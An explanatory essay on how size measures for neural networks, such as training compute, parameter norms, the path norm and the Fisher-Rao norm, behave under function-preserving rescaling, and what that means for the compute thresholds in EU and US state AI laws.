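# Rescaling-invariant measures of neural network size for legal thresholds

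## Size thresholds in law and the rescaling problem

A size threshold in AI law is a number that determines which models a rule covers. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and all four measure size by the amount of computation used to train the model. A law could instead measure the number of adjustable values inside the model, the overall magnitude of those values, the size of the smallest circuit that would do the same job, or how well the model predicts text. Whoever holds the model can change some of these measurements without changing anything the model does.

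A measure is invariant under a set of changes if none of them alters its value. No useful measure is invariant under every change, so a law's drafters need to know which changes leave a given measure the same, and whether those include the changes someone would make to avoid the law.

### Networks, parameters and operations

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer uses to turn input numbers into output numbers. In a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the input numbers encode text and the output numbers are probabilities for the next piece of text.

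The function consists of many copies of one small part, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, adds another number (the bias), and applies a simple operation to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which changes a negative total z to 0 and leaves a positive one unchanged. The operation must be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line, because a chain of weighted sums of any length reduces to a single weighted sum.

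In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) describe the standard layered network, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each hidden layer (any layer between input and output) computes ReLU(Wh + b), where h is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is the table of weights between the two layers and b is the list of biases. The output layer computes the weighted sums without applying the ReLU.

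The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call both "weights". A toy network with 3 inputs, one hidden layer of 4 neurons and 2 outputs has 12 + 8 = 20 weights and 4 + 2 = 6 biases, so 26 parameters. Large language models have billions or more. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already defines a model weight as a number inside a frontier model that training adjusts and that affects how the model turns inputs into outputs. The statute uses the term in rules about theft and tampering, not to measure size.

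Training sets the parameters. The developer starts with random values, then many times over feeds in examples, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. A language model first goes through a long stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very broad collection. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on narrower material, usually for much less time. In reinforcement learning, another later stage, the model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well.

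Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, under a stated counting rule. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A FLOP is an amount of work, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips, running at full speed, would need 116 days.

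### The thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, consolidated text of July 2026). A developer may rebut this presumption by demonstrating that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out. Conversely, the Commission can decide to put a model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

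The European Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold for classifying a model as "general-purpose". The law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* gives it as 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had reached at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked, but state legislators kept the figure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and widely adaptable) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification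 by the developer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, and the amendment dropped both features. The replacement definitions, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follow California's almost word for word. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

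The Illinois General Assembly copied the same sentence into its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The legislature's web page omits the superscript and prints the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as "1026". Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). All three states apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

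Two House members published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, announced in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation reports that the draft's compute figure matches the states'. The draft is narrower in one respect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, because it adds a revenue threshold for all "frontier developers", whereas the states apply theirs only to the "large" tier. A bill from the same framework, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

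Thresholds in proposed treaties span a much wider range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for verifying or enforcing international limits on AI and finds compute thresholds in four. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor it from 10^22, and separately cap training after the main run at 10^23. Al Ramiah and colleagues would put the ban at 10^25. Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would ban training above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. These last two proposals would also cap speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

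| Instrument | Threshold (training operations) | What follows above it | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25, floating-point | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, hence systemic risk | In force | AI Act Service Desk |
| European Commission guidelines | 10^23, floating-point | Counts as a general-purpose model, if it generates language, images or video | Guidance | BCLP |
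| California SB 53 | 10^26, integer or floating-point | Frontier model | Enacted 29 September 2025 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26, integer or floating-point | Frontier model | Effective 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | 10^26, integer or floating-point | Frontier model | Effective 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |
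| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Frontier model | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for Data Innovation |
| Treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^22) | Ban (monitoring) | Proposal | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Treaty proposal, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Ban | Proposal | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Treaty proposals, Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 (10^25) | Ban (licence) | Proposals | Koopmanschap and Barten |

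The highest figure is a hundred thousand times the lowest, but all of them are counts of training operations. Some legal wording elsewhere counts parameters. None of the instruments in the table uses a norm (a single number for the overall magnitude of the parameters), an effective dimension (the number of independent ways in which changing the parameters changes what the network does) or a circuit size. There is no legal practice to consult on these measures, so any judgment about how they would work in a statute is an inference from the mathematics.

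Training compute has many critics as a basis for legal thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the present definitions and wants one based on capabilities. Training compute describes a model's history, so a critic might reasonably prefer to measure the finished model, which is what could do harm. However, many different lists of parameters can define the same finished model.

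### Rescaling a neuron

Take one ReLU neuron anywhere in a network and choose a positive number c. Multiply the neuron's incoming weights and its bias by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c. This is node-wise rescaling, and it leaves the network's function exactly as it was. Let w stand for the incoming weights, b for the bias, x for the neuron's inputs and a for any one of the outgoing weights. The proof takes two lines:

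For c > 0, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), because multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign of z.

Hence (a/c)·max(0, c(w·x + b)) = (a/c)·c·max(0, w·x + b) = a·max(0, w·x + b).

The smallest possible example has one input, one neuron, no bias and one output:

f(x) = a·max(0, wx), with w = 2 and a = 3.

For positive x this is 6x, and for negative x it is 0. Rescaling with c = 10 gives w = 20 and a = 0.3. At x = 1.5 the original network computes 2 × 1.5 = 3 and then 3 × 3 = 9, while the rescaled one computes 20 × 1.5 = 30 and then 0.3 × 30 = 9. At x = −1 both give 0. The two networks give the same output for every input, so no one could distinguish them from inputs and outputs alone.

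A measure of size might differ between the two versions of the network. The sum of the squared parameters is 4 + 9 = 13 before the rescaling and 400 + 0.09 = 400.09 after it. If a statute set its threshold at 100, the same function would fall below the threshold in one version and above it in the other. Other measures stay the same. Both versions have two parameters, and the product of the weights along the route from input to output is 6 in both. Rescaling also doesn't change the number of operations that went into training the network.

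The scaling factor c must be positive. With c = −1, the neuron would compute max(0, −wx), which is nonzero only where the original neuron outputs zero, and dividing the outgoing weight by −1 would not restore the original function.

In a bigger network, each hidden neuron has its own factor. The general rule from Bona-Pellissier and colleagues multiplies the weight from neuron u to neuron v by the ratio of v's factor to u's, and multiplies the bias of v by v's factor. The factors of the input and output neurons stay at 1, so that the network still accepts and returns the same numbers. A network with a thousand hidden neurons thus has a thousand factors that anyone can change independently without affecting its behaviour.

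On a real computer, parameters have limited precision, so rescaling by a factor of 10 introduces rounding errors in the last digits, and an enormous factor can push a value outside the range of the number format. Rescaling by a power of two, such as 2 or 4, avoids the rounding because it changes only the exponent. A legal definition could not rely on these limits to prevent rescaling.

Reordering the neurons within a layer, while keeping each neuron's connections, also leaves the function unchanged. For a ReLU network of fixed layout, reordering and rescaling may be the only such changes. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues review theorems showing that, under some conditions on the layout and the parameters, the function determines the parameters except for the order of the neurons and the rescaling. They also describe an algorithm that approximately reconstructs a network's layout and parameters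 by querying it with well-chosen inputs, again up to order and rescaling. An agency that could query a model without limit and reverse-engineer it perfectly would therefore still not know whether the developer's copy had w = 2 or w = 20, because both versions behave identically.

Large language models use a layout called the transformer, and many replace ReLU with a smoother operation, for which the first line of the proof fails. Some rescaling is still possible. Wherever two tables of weights act in direct succession, with only plain sums between them, multiplying the first by c and dividing the second by c leaves the model's output unchanged. In this case c can also be negative.

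### Three kinds of change

Rescaling is a function-preserving rewrite, meaning a change to a trained network that leaves every output the same. Other examples are reordering neurons and adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The model's holder can make such changes with almost no compute and no new data.

Changes of unit, by contrast, leave the model and its history as they are and alter only how they are measured. The plainest example is the rule for counting operations. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and this pair of steps can be counted as one operation or two. A training run with 6 × 10^25 such pairs is under the American threshold on the first convention and over it, at 1.2 × 10^26, on the second. The tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces a language model handles, causes a similar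 problem for measures of prediction. If a model incurs a total penalty of 500 for its wrong guesses on a passage, the average is 2.0 per piece when the passage is cut into 250 pieces and 2.5 when it is cut into 200, even though the passage as a whole is predicted equally well.

Number format also affects a model's size. A model with a billion parameters takes up two gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and one gigabyte at 8 bits, but the shorter format rounds the parameters, which slightly alters the outputs. The Center for Data Innovation lists this step, quantization, with distillation and pruning as a way of deriving a cheaper model from an expensive one, which is a fair description when the rounding is severe. Format also affects how training computation is counted. The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations, while the three states also count integer operations. On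 a literal reading, a developer who moved some of the work to integer arithmetic would lower the European total without changing the American one.

A developer may also reach equal capability by finding a more efficient training method, starting from somebody else's model, or running a smaller model for longer on each answer. These methods are not rescalings, because each produces a different network, with different outputs, that is about as good at the things people care about. A function-preserving rewrite such as the one above rescales a model in the strict sense, and a change of unit does so in the loose sense in which one rescales the axis of a graph.

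Function-preserving rewrites and changes of unit need different remedies. Drafters can guard against rewrites by choosing a measure that provably stays the same under them, and against changes of unit by naming the unit and the counting rule in the definition. Neither remedy helps when a developer reaches the same capability by another route. No theorem guarantees that equally capable models used the same amount of compute or have the same number of parameters, and only empirical evidence can show how much they differ.

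### Five tests for a measure

The first question about any candidate measure is which changes leave it the same, and a claim of invariance should always name them. Parameter count, for example, is unaffected by rescaling but increases when someone adds a useless neuron.

A regulator must also be able to compute the number, and the evidence needed depends on the measure. Measures based on the parameters require access to the parameters, which developers guard closely. Measuring training compute requires records of the training run. Measuring prediction quality requires only the ability to run the model on a test text and read its probabilities. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for checking compliance. Such an auditor could presumably be given the parameters and add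 up their squares if the law required it. Some measures, however, are hard to calculate even with full access.

The third test is timing, which is hard for any property of a finished model to pass, because a developer needs to know before training ends whether the rules will apply. The recitals to the EU's AI Act assume that a developer can know this, since, as Pinsent Masons reports, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning. California goes further and relies on this foresight in its definition of a "frontier developer", which includes someone who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. A budget or purchase order can prove an intention to use 10^26 operations, but it would be odd for a developer to aim for a particular sum of squared parameters, and even harder to prove that it had.

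The number should also be related to capability, since that is what legislators care about. Article 51 explicitly treats compute as grounds for presuming high-impact capabilities. California's findings concern both the risks from the most advanced systems and the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Size is a proxy for all of this, and the one-neuron network shows how badly a proxy can fail. With a suitable c, its sum of squares can exceed any limit, but its graph is still a straight line with a kink in it.

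Last, a developer should find it hard to lower the number without losing capability. This test decides whether a threshold would still work when a developer has an incentive to evade it. Rescaling a model with a trillion parameters takes about 10^12 multiplications, a hundred-trillionth of the American threshold, so a developer can change any measure that is sensitive to rescaling with very little computation. To halve training compute, however, a developer has to give up some capability or do the research needed to find a better method.

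A developer who wants to stay outside a rule wants a low measured size, so a change that can only raise it is of no use for avoidance. In the one-neuron example, going from 13 to 400.09 would put the model over a limit of 100. Upward changes can still do some harm, by catching a modest model whose parameters happen to be on an inflated scale, or by leaving it unclear which of many equivalent versions the law applies to. A statute could deal with both problems by defining a model's size as the lowest value among all its equivalent versions. That definition is invariant by construction, but somebody has to find the lowest value, which is easy for one neuron and can be very hard for a large network.

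Lowering a model's count of operations deserves more attention in some jurisdictions than in others. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations, based on its capabilities or impact. California, New York and Illinois share definitions that distinguish frontier models from other foundation models only by the count of operations, so a developer who gets the count below the threshold no longer has a frontier model under those definitions.

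## Norms of the parameters

The sum of the squared parameters is among the easiest measures of size to compute for a finished model. Its square root is the Euclidean norm, so a cap on either also limits the other.

Learning theorists began studying norms because the number of parameters explained little about generalisation, meaning how well a network's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones. A network with far more parameters than training examples often predicts new examples well, and Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) argued in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that something other than network size must control this. A norm was a natural candidate, but generalisation is quite different from what a legislator wants to know.

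### The lowest sum of squares

In the one-neuron network f(x) = a·max(0, wx), with w = 2 and a = 3, the sum of squares is 13, and rescaling by 10 raises it to 400.09. Rescaling can also lower it, though not by much. For any w and a,

(|w| − |a|)² ≥ 0, and therefore w² + a² ≥ 2|a||w|.

The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, applied to w² and a², gives w² + a² ≥ 2|a||w|. Rescaling keeps the product |a||w| at 6, so the sum of squares is never below 12. It equals 12 when both weights have size √6, which happens at c = √1.5, or about 1.22.

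The same rule holds for a neuron with several inputs, with the Euclidean norm of its incoming weights in place of |w|. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved the general form for deeper ReLU networks in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. If γ is the smallest product of layer norms among networks with d layers of weights that compute a given function, then the smallest sum of squared weights for that function is d·γ^(2/d). A network whose product of norms is γ reaches this minimum when all its layers have equal norms. With d = 2 and γ = 6, the formula again gives 12.

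The lowest sum of squared weights over rescalings alone is not hard to find, even for a large ReLU network. If each neuron's factor is written as e^u, every squared weight becomes a constant times an exponential in the u's. A sum of such terms is convex, so a program that lowers it step by step cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest value. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) describes an existing method, Equinormalization, that does something close to this after every training step. It is hard to find the lowest sum over every possible rewrite of the network, including rewrites that merge, remove or add neurons.

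Ordinary training already tends to balance a network. Most developers use weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared parameters, and rescaling an unbalanced network can always reduce that penalty without affecting accuracy. The effect is imperfect, as *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* argues that weight decay controls a network's real scale poorly because scale can shift from layer to layer. Still, a developer with a well-balanced ReLU network would gain little by rescaling it to get under a cap. Normalisation layers allow rescaling to reduce the norm much further.

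### Normalisation layers

Nearly all large networks contain layers that standardise the numbers passing through them. During training, batch normalisation takes each neuron's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same across the neurons of one layer, for one input at a time. RMS normalisation, common in recent language models, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

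output_i = g_i · z_i / √(mean of z² + ε).

Here the z's are the incoming numbers, g_i is a gain learned during training, and ε is a small constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the weights that produce the z's by c multiplies the numerator by c and the denominator by almost exactly c, so the two factors cancel except for a small error due to ε.

Suppose the z's have a root mean square of 1 and somebody divides the weights feeding them by 10. The outputs fall by about 0.05 per cent, while the sum of squares of those weights falls by 99 per cent. If they also change ε from 10^-5 to 10^-7, the outputs do not change. They can repeat both changes until the weights become too small for the number format.

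Rescaling a network with batch normalisation takes one more step. After training, the layer uses stored averages instead of computing new ones, so the model's holder must rescale those too. With the averages fixed, the layer is just another weighted sum, and *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) treats it as one.

In a network that normalises after every hidden layer, almost all the parameters can shrink in this way. The exceptions are the output layer and the gains and shifts just before it. A cap on the raw norm would therefore barely constrain such a network. In a typical transformer, by contrast, each block reads a running total through a normalisation layer and adds its result to that total. All the matrices that write to the total can shrink by a common factor, but the matrices that read from it cannot automatically be shrunk as well.

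### Attention matrices

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the network multiplies a list of numbers x by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, to produce a "query" and a "key". The score that determines how much position i draws on position j is

score = (x_i W_Q)·(x_j W_K) = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ.

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible square matrix A, replacing W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves that product, and so every score, unchanged. An attention unit with queries of length 128 therefore has 128 × 128 = 16,384 free numbers, the entries of A, whereas a ReLU neuron has one free scaling factor.

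The sum of squares for the pair still has a minimum over all choices of A. It equals twice the sum of the singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ, the matrix counterpart of 2|a||w|, and standard software can compute it. Many language models rotate queries and keys through an angle that depends on position, which complicates the calculation because A must then commute with the rotations. This reduces the number of free values in A from 16,384 to 128.

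A second pair of matrices, for "values" and outputs, has the full freedom with or without rotations. The output matrix adds to the running total, so it can shrink along with the other matrices that add to it, and the value matrix can shrink by transferring its scale to the output matrix. In a typical transformer, a cap would therefore constrain mainly the query and key matrices, the matrix that turns the final total into word scores, and part of the layers between attention steps.

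### The path norm

A better approach is to build the measure from quantities that rescaling cannot change, such as the product of the weights along the one-neuron network's only route, which is 6. The path norm extends this to any ReLU network by multiplying the absolute weights along each route from an input to an output and adding up the products. Rescaling a neuron by c multiplies one weight on each route through it by c and divides the next by c, so every product stays the same. Biases count as weights from an extra input fixed at 1. A squared version takes the square root of the sum of the squared products.

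The number of routes is enormous. Lebeurrier and colleagues put it at around 10^53 for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 12 million parameters. Fortunately nobody has to list them. The algorithm takes one pass:

1. Replace every weight and bias by its absolute value.
2. Feed in the number 1 at every input.
3. Run the network once and add up the outputs.

For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden neurons, with incoming weights (1, −2) and (3, 0.5) and outgoing weights 2 and −1. Multiplying the absolute weights along each of the four routes and adding the products gives 2 + 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 9.5. The single pass, with absolute weights and both inputs set to 1, gives hidden values of 3 and 3.5 and an output of 3 × 2 + 3.5 × 1 = 9.5. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only their largest input, need a small modification, which Gonon and colleagues supply.

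*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) shows that the path norm can also be found by minimising over rescalings. The quantity minimised is the largest norm of incoming weights at any single neuron, and its lowest value, raised to the power of the network's depth, equals the path norm. In the example, the best rescaling makes both weights √6, and √6 squared is 6. If a statute defined size as the lowest value among rescaled versions of a network, that value could, for this particular norm, be computed in one pass.

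Other rewrites still change the path norm. Splitting the neuron into two copies, each with w = 2 and a = 1.5, gives two routes of 3, so the absolute version stays at 6. The squared version drops to √(9 + 9), about 4.24, and with k copies it is 6/√k. A developer could therefore make the squared version as small as desired by adding copies. Adding two neurons that cancel each other, with w = 1 and a = 5 and −5, doesn't change the function but raises the absolute version to 16 and the squared version to about 9.27.

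The absolute version of the path norm is an upper bound on the network's steepness. If no input changes by more than some amount, the changes in the outputs add up to at most the path norm times that amount. For the original neuron, the bound is exact, because the path norm and the slope are both 6. With the cancelling pair, the bound is 16, but the slope is still 6.

### The Fisher-Rao norm

Measuring parameters by their effect helps give the same number to any two networks that compute the same function. In *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017) multiply each parameter by the rate at which the error on an example changes with that parameter, and add up the results. They square this total, average it over examples, and take the square root to get the Fisher-Rao norm. The norm measures how fast the error changes when all the parameters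 grow by the same small percentage.

For a ReLU network without biases and with L hidden layers, growing every parameter by a small percentage grows the output by L + 1 times that percentage. The definition therefore collapses to a formula in which the individual parameters no longer appear:

(Fisher-Rao norm)² = (L + 1)² × average of (f · ∂error/∂f)².

If the error is the absolute difference between output and target, the Fisher-Rao norm is L + 1 times the root mean square of the output. If the inputs 1 and −1 are equally likely, the neuron's outputs are 6 and 0, their root mean square is 4.24, and the norm is 8.49. Rescaling, splitting and cancelling pairs do not change the norm, because two networks with the same layout that compute the same function have equal Fisher-Rao norms.

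Rescaling does not change the norm, but other changes that preserve the function can. For example, inserting a second hidden neuron with weight 1 between the first and the output raises L + 1 from 2 to 3 and the norm to 12.73. The norm also depends on the examples and error measure used. The formula requires ReLU or a similar operation, so it does not cover the smoother operations in many language models.

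The table gives each measure for several versions of the one-neuron network. All but the last compute the same function.

| Version | Sum of squares | Lowest sum over rescalings | Path norm, absolute | Path norm, squared version | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, a = 3 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8.49 |
| Rescaled by 10 | 400.09 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8.49 |
| Neuron split in two | 12.5 | 12 | 6 | 4.24 | 8.49 |
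| Cancelling pair added | 65 | 32 | 16 | 9.27 | 8.49 |
| Extra layer of weight 1 | 14 | 9.91 | 6 | 6 | 12.73 |
| Output in a unit ten times smaller | 904 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 84.9 |

### Norms of trained networks

In 2023, Gonon and colleagues computed path norms for five publicly available ResNets, image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The absolute path norm was 1.3 × 10^30 for ResNet-18 and too large for the 32-bit number format for the other four. The theory they were testing would have given a useful guarantee about accuracy on new images only if the norm were about 10 or less.

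The squared version gave 250 for ResNet-18, the smallest network, but only 110 for ResNet-34, the second smallest, and 8.9 × 10^10 for ResNet-152. The choice between two reasonable definitions therefore changes the result for a single network by almost 28 orders of magnitude. A drafter would have to choose one, with little mathematical reason to prefer either as a measure of capability.

Their pruning experiment is more damaging to the idea of a threshold. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights from ResNet-18, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After 19 rounds, the absolute path norm had fallen from about 10^30 to about 10^17. Each round cut the norm by a factor of roughly three to ten. For the first 11 rounds, over which the norm fell by at least five orders of magnitude, the pruned network was more accurate than the original.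 Unlike a rescaling, though, the retraining takes compute.

In a follow-up, *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) turned the path norm into a distance between two networks. They multiply the signed weights along each route in each network, then add up the absolute differences between the two networks' products. If matching weights have the same sign, the networks' outputs can differ by at most this distance times the largest input value (or 1, if that is larger). Ordinary distances between parameters give no comparable guarantee, because rescaling one network can make them arbitrarily large without changing its outputs.

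When one network comes from the other by deleting weights or rounding them towards zero, the distance is the difference between the two path norms. The path-norm routine took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18 on one Nvidia A100 chip. But the ceiling this distance gives is far too high to help an auditor check that a compressed model is still essentially the one the developer registered. ResNet-18's path norm is about 10^30, so shrinking every weight by one per cent would change it by at least 10^28.

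The distance was useful for choosing which weights to delete. On ResNet-18, deleting the weights that contribute least to the path norm gave the same final accuracy as the usual method of deleting the smallest weights, when between 10 and 80 per cent of weights were deleted. After a random rescaling, the usual method selected different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while the path-based method selected the same weights as before.

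Cheng, Zhang and colleagues reported the broadest recent test in June 2026, in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* They trained populations of image classifiers with varied training settings and recorded each model's generalisation gap, which is its test error minus its training error (both measured as average penalties). They paired four measures of complexity with four of sharpness, which is how quickly the training error rises when the parameters move. They then compared pairs of models in which one had both lower complexity and lower sharpness. That model should have the smaller gap. The contradiction rate is the share of cases in which it did not, and would be about 50 per cent by chance.

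With a standard curvature measure of sharpness, the contradiction rate for ResNet-18 models without batch normalisation was 49.5 per cent for the raw parameter norm and 61.0 per cent for the path norm (squared and adjusted for depth). Measuring sharpness over a wider neighbourhood cut these rates to 3.4 and 5.1 per cent, but they rose to 29.9 and 36.8 per cent when Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures. The "function norm" gave a rate of 2.1 per cent on the same pool. It measures the overall size of the model's outputs on a fixed reference dataset and ignores the parameters.

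The path norm did no better than the raw norm here, despite its invariance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps weights fairly balanced, so the raw norm's sensitivity to rescaling seldom matters. A regulator could not rely on the weights staying balanced, since a developer trying to get under a cap has every reason to unbalance them. The path norm also did not extend naturally to the vision transformers in the study. Even the function norm failed on one group, wide ResNets without batch normalisation, with a contradiction rate of 31.3 per cent.

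### Flatness

A trained network's parameters are at or near a minimum of the training error. According to an old idea, networks generalise better when this minimum is wide and flat than when it is narrow, or sharp. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling makes most definitions of flatness arbitrary for ReLU networks.

If we train the one-neuron network on one example, x = 1 with target 6, and define the error as half the squared difference, ½(aw − 6)², both versions fit perfectly. The curvature of the error is a² in the direction of w and w² in the direction of a, so the total curvature in this case equals the sum of squares of the parameters. It is 13 for the first version and 400.09 for the second. By this measure, the second version is about thirty times sharper than the first, although both are the same function.

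Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the largest curvature at essentially any minimum exceed any chosen value, and in deep networks it can do this in many directions at once. The volume of the surrounding low-error region cannot be used to compare flatness either, because it is infinite for every minimum. Measuring flatness by the worst error within a small distance is also unreliable, because rescaling can shrink a layer until a step within that distance sets its weights to zero. For a variant that checks only a random subset of directions, Dinh and colleagues could not show the same flaw until they allowed a form of normalisation that makes the length of the weights irrelevant.

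Flatness can be redefined so that rescaling does not change it. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) introduces one such curvature measure and uses it to confirm an earlier finding that training on large batches leads to sharper minima than training on small ones. Invariance removes one objection to a measure but does not show that the measure tracks anything useful. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that solutions found with large datasets are probably sharp when measured on smaller datasets, and that none of the flat solutions in its high-dimensional experiments performed as well as the sharp ones.

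### Rescaling and further training

Two versions of a network that give identical outputs can behave very differently when trained further. Suppose the target for x = 1 changes from 6 to 7, and one training step moves each weight by 0.01 times its effect on the output times the shortfall of 1. In the original version, w goes from 2 to 2.03 and a from 3 to 3.02, so the output rises to 6.13. In the rescaled version, w goes from 20 to 20.003 and a from 0.3 to 0.5, so the output rises to 10.0, well past the target. Although the sum of squares describes the function poorly, it sets the speed of learning. The output changes by about 0.01 times that sum, which is 0.01 × 13 = 0.13 in the original version and 0.01 × 400 = 4 in the rescaled one.

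In the *Path-SGD* experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues saw the same effect on image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each. Before training, they rescaled 2,000 randomly chosen neurons by factors of around ten. Two standard training methods did much worse after this rescaling, with errors often too large to fit on the plots. Path-SGD, a method they designed to be invariant to rescaling, gave identical error curves with and without it.

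Rescaling can also speed up training. Lebeurrier and colleagues rescale a network once, before training, to even out how strongly the route products respond to changes in the parameters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, some of their networks reached the same training accuracy in as little as two-thirds of the passes over the data. The rescaling took at most about as long as one pass.

The scaling can even determine what individual neurons learn. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) trains eight neurons with identical initial contributions to imitate a single target neuron. If all eight start with the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, each learns an equal share of the target. If one starts with a relatively large outgoing weight and the other seven with relatively small ones, that neuron learns the whole target and the others'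 contributions fade to zero. The final predictions are the same in both cases. For a single neuron, Wang proves that the time needed to learn the target's direction can differ between two opposite scalings by a factor that grows with the square of the imbalance.

So two networks that compute the same function may not train equally well, at least under a fixed training method. It seems right for a legal threshold to ignore this difference, because anyone who receives a badly scaled ReLU model can rebalance it with very little computation before fine-tuning. A developer therefore could not use scaling to make a released model permanently hard to modify.

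### Norms as legal thresholds

The norms differ widely in their invariance, as the table shows. Even the rescaling-invariant ones depend on the units of the network's inputs and outputs. An image network may take pixel values from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1, and converting a network without biases from the first scale to the second multiplies its path norm by 255. Language models avoid this problem with inputs, because their inputs are entries in a vocabulary. But a developer could divide the final layer by 10 and have the surrounding software multiply the scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities. This would reduce the path norm of the parameter file by a factor of ten without changing anything users would notice. A statute would therefore have to specify where the model ends and the software begins.

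The norms are easy to compute for the networks that the theory covers, but those are mostly not the networks that legislators have in mind. The path-norm tools of Gonon and colleagues exclude attention and rely on ReLU-like operations. Lebeurrier and colleagues found that rescaling still approximately preserves the function for some smoother operations, but a legal threshold needs an exact rule. The sum of squares works for any architecture, but it is the easiest measure to manipulate.

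The final value of each of these norms depends on weight decay, the learning rate and the length of training, and no standard method predicts it before the run. The developer controls those settings, so a norm threshold would give developers an incentive to choose them with the law in mind.

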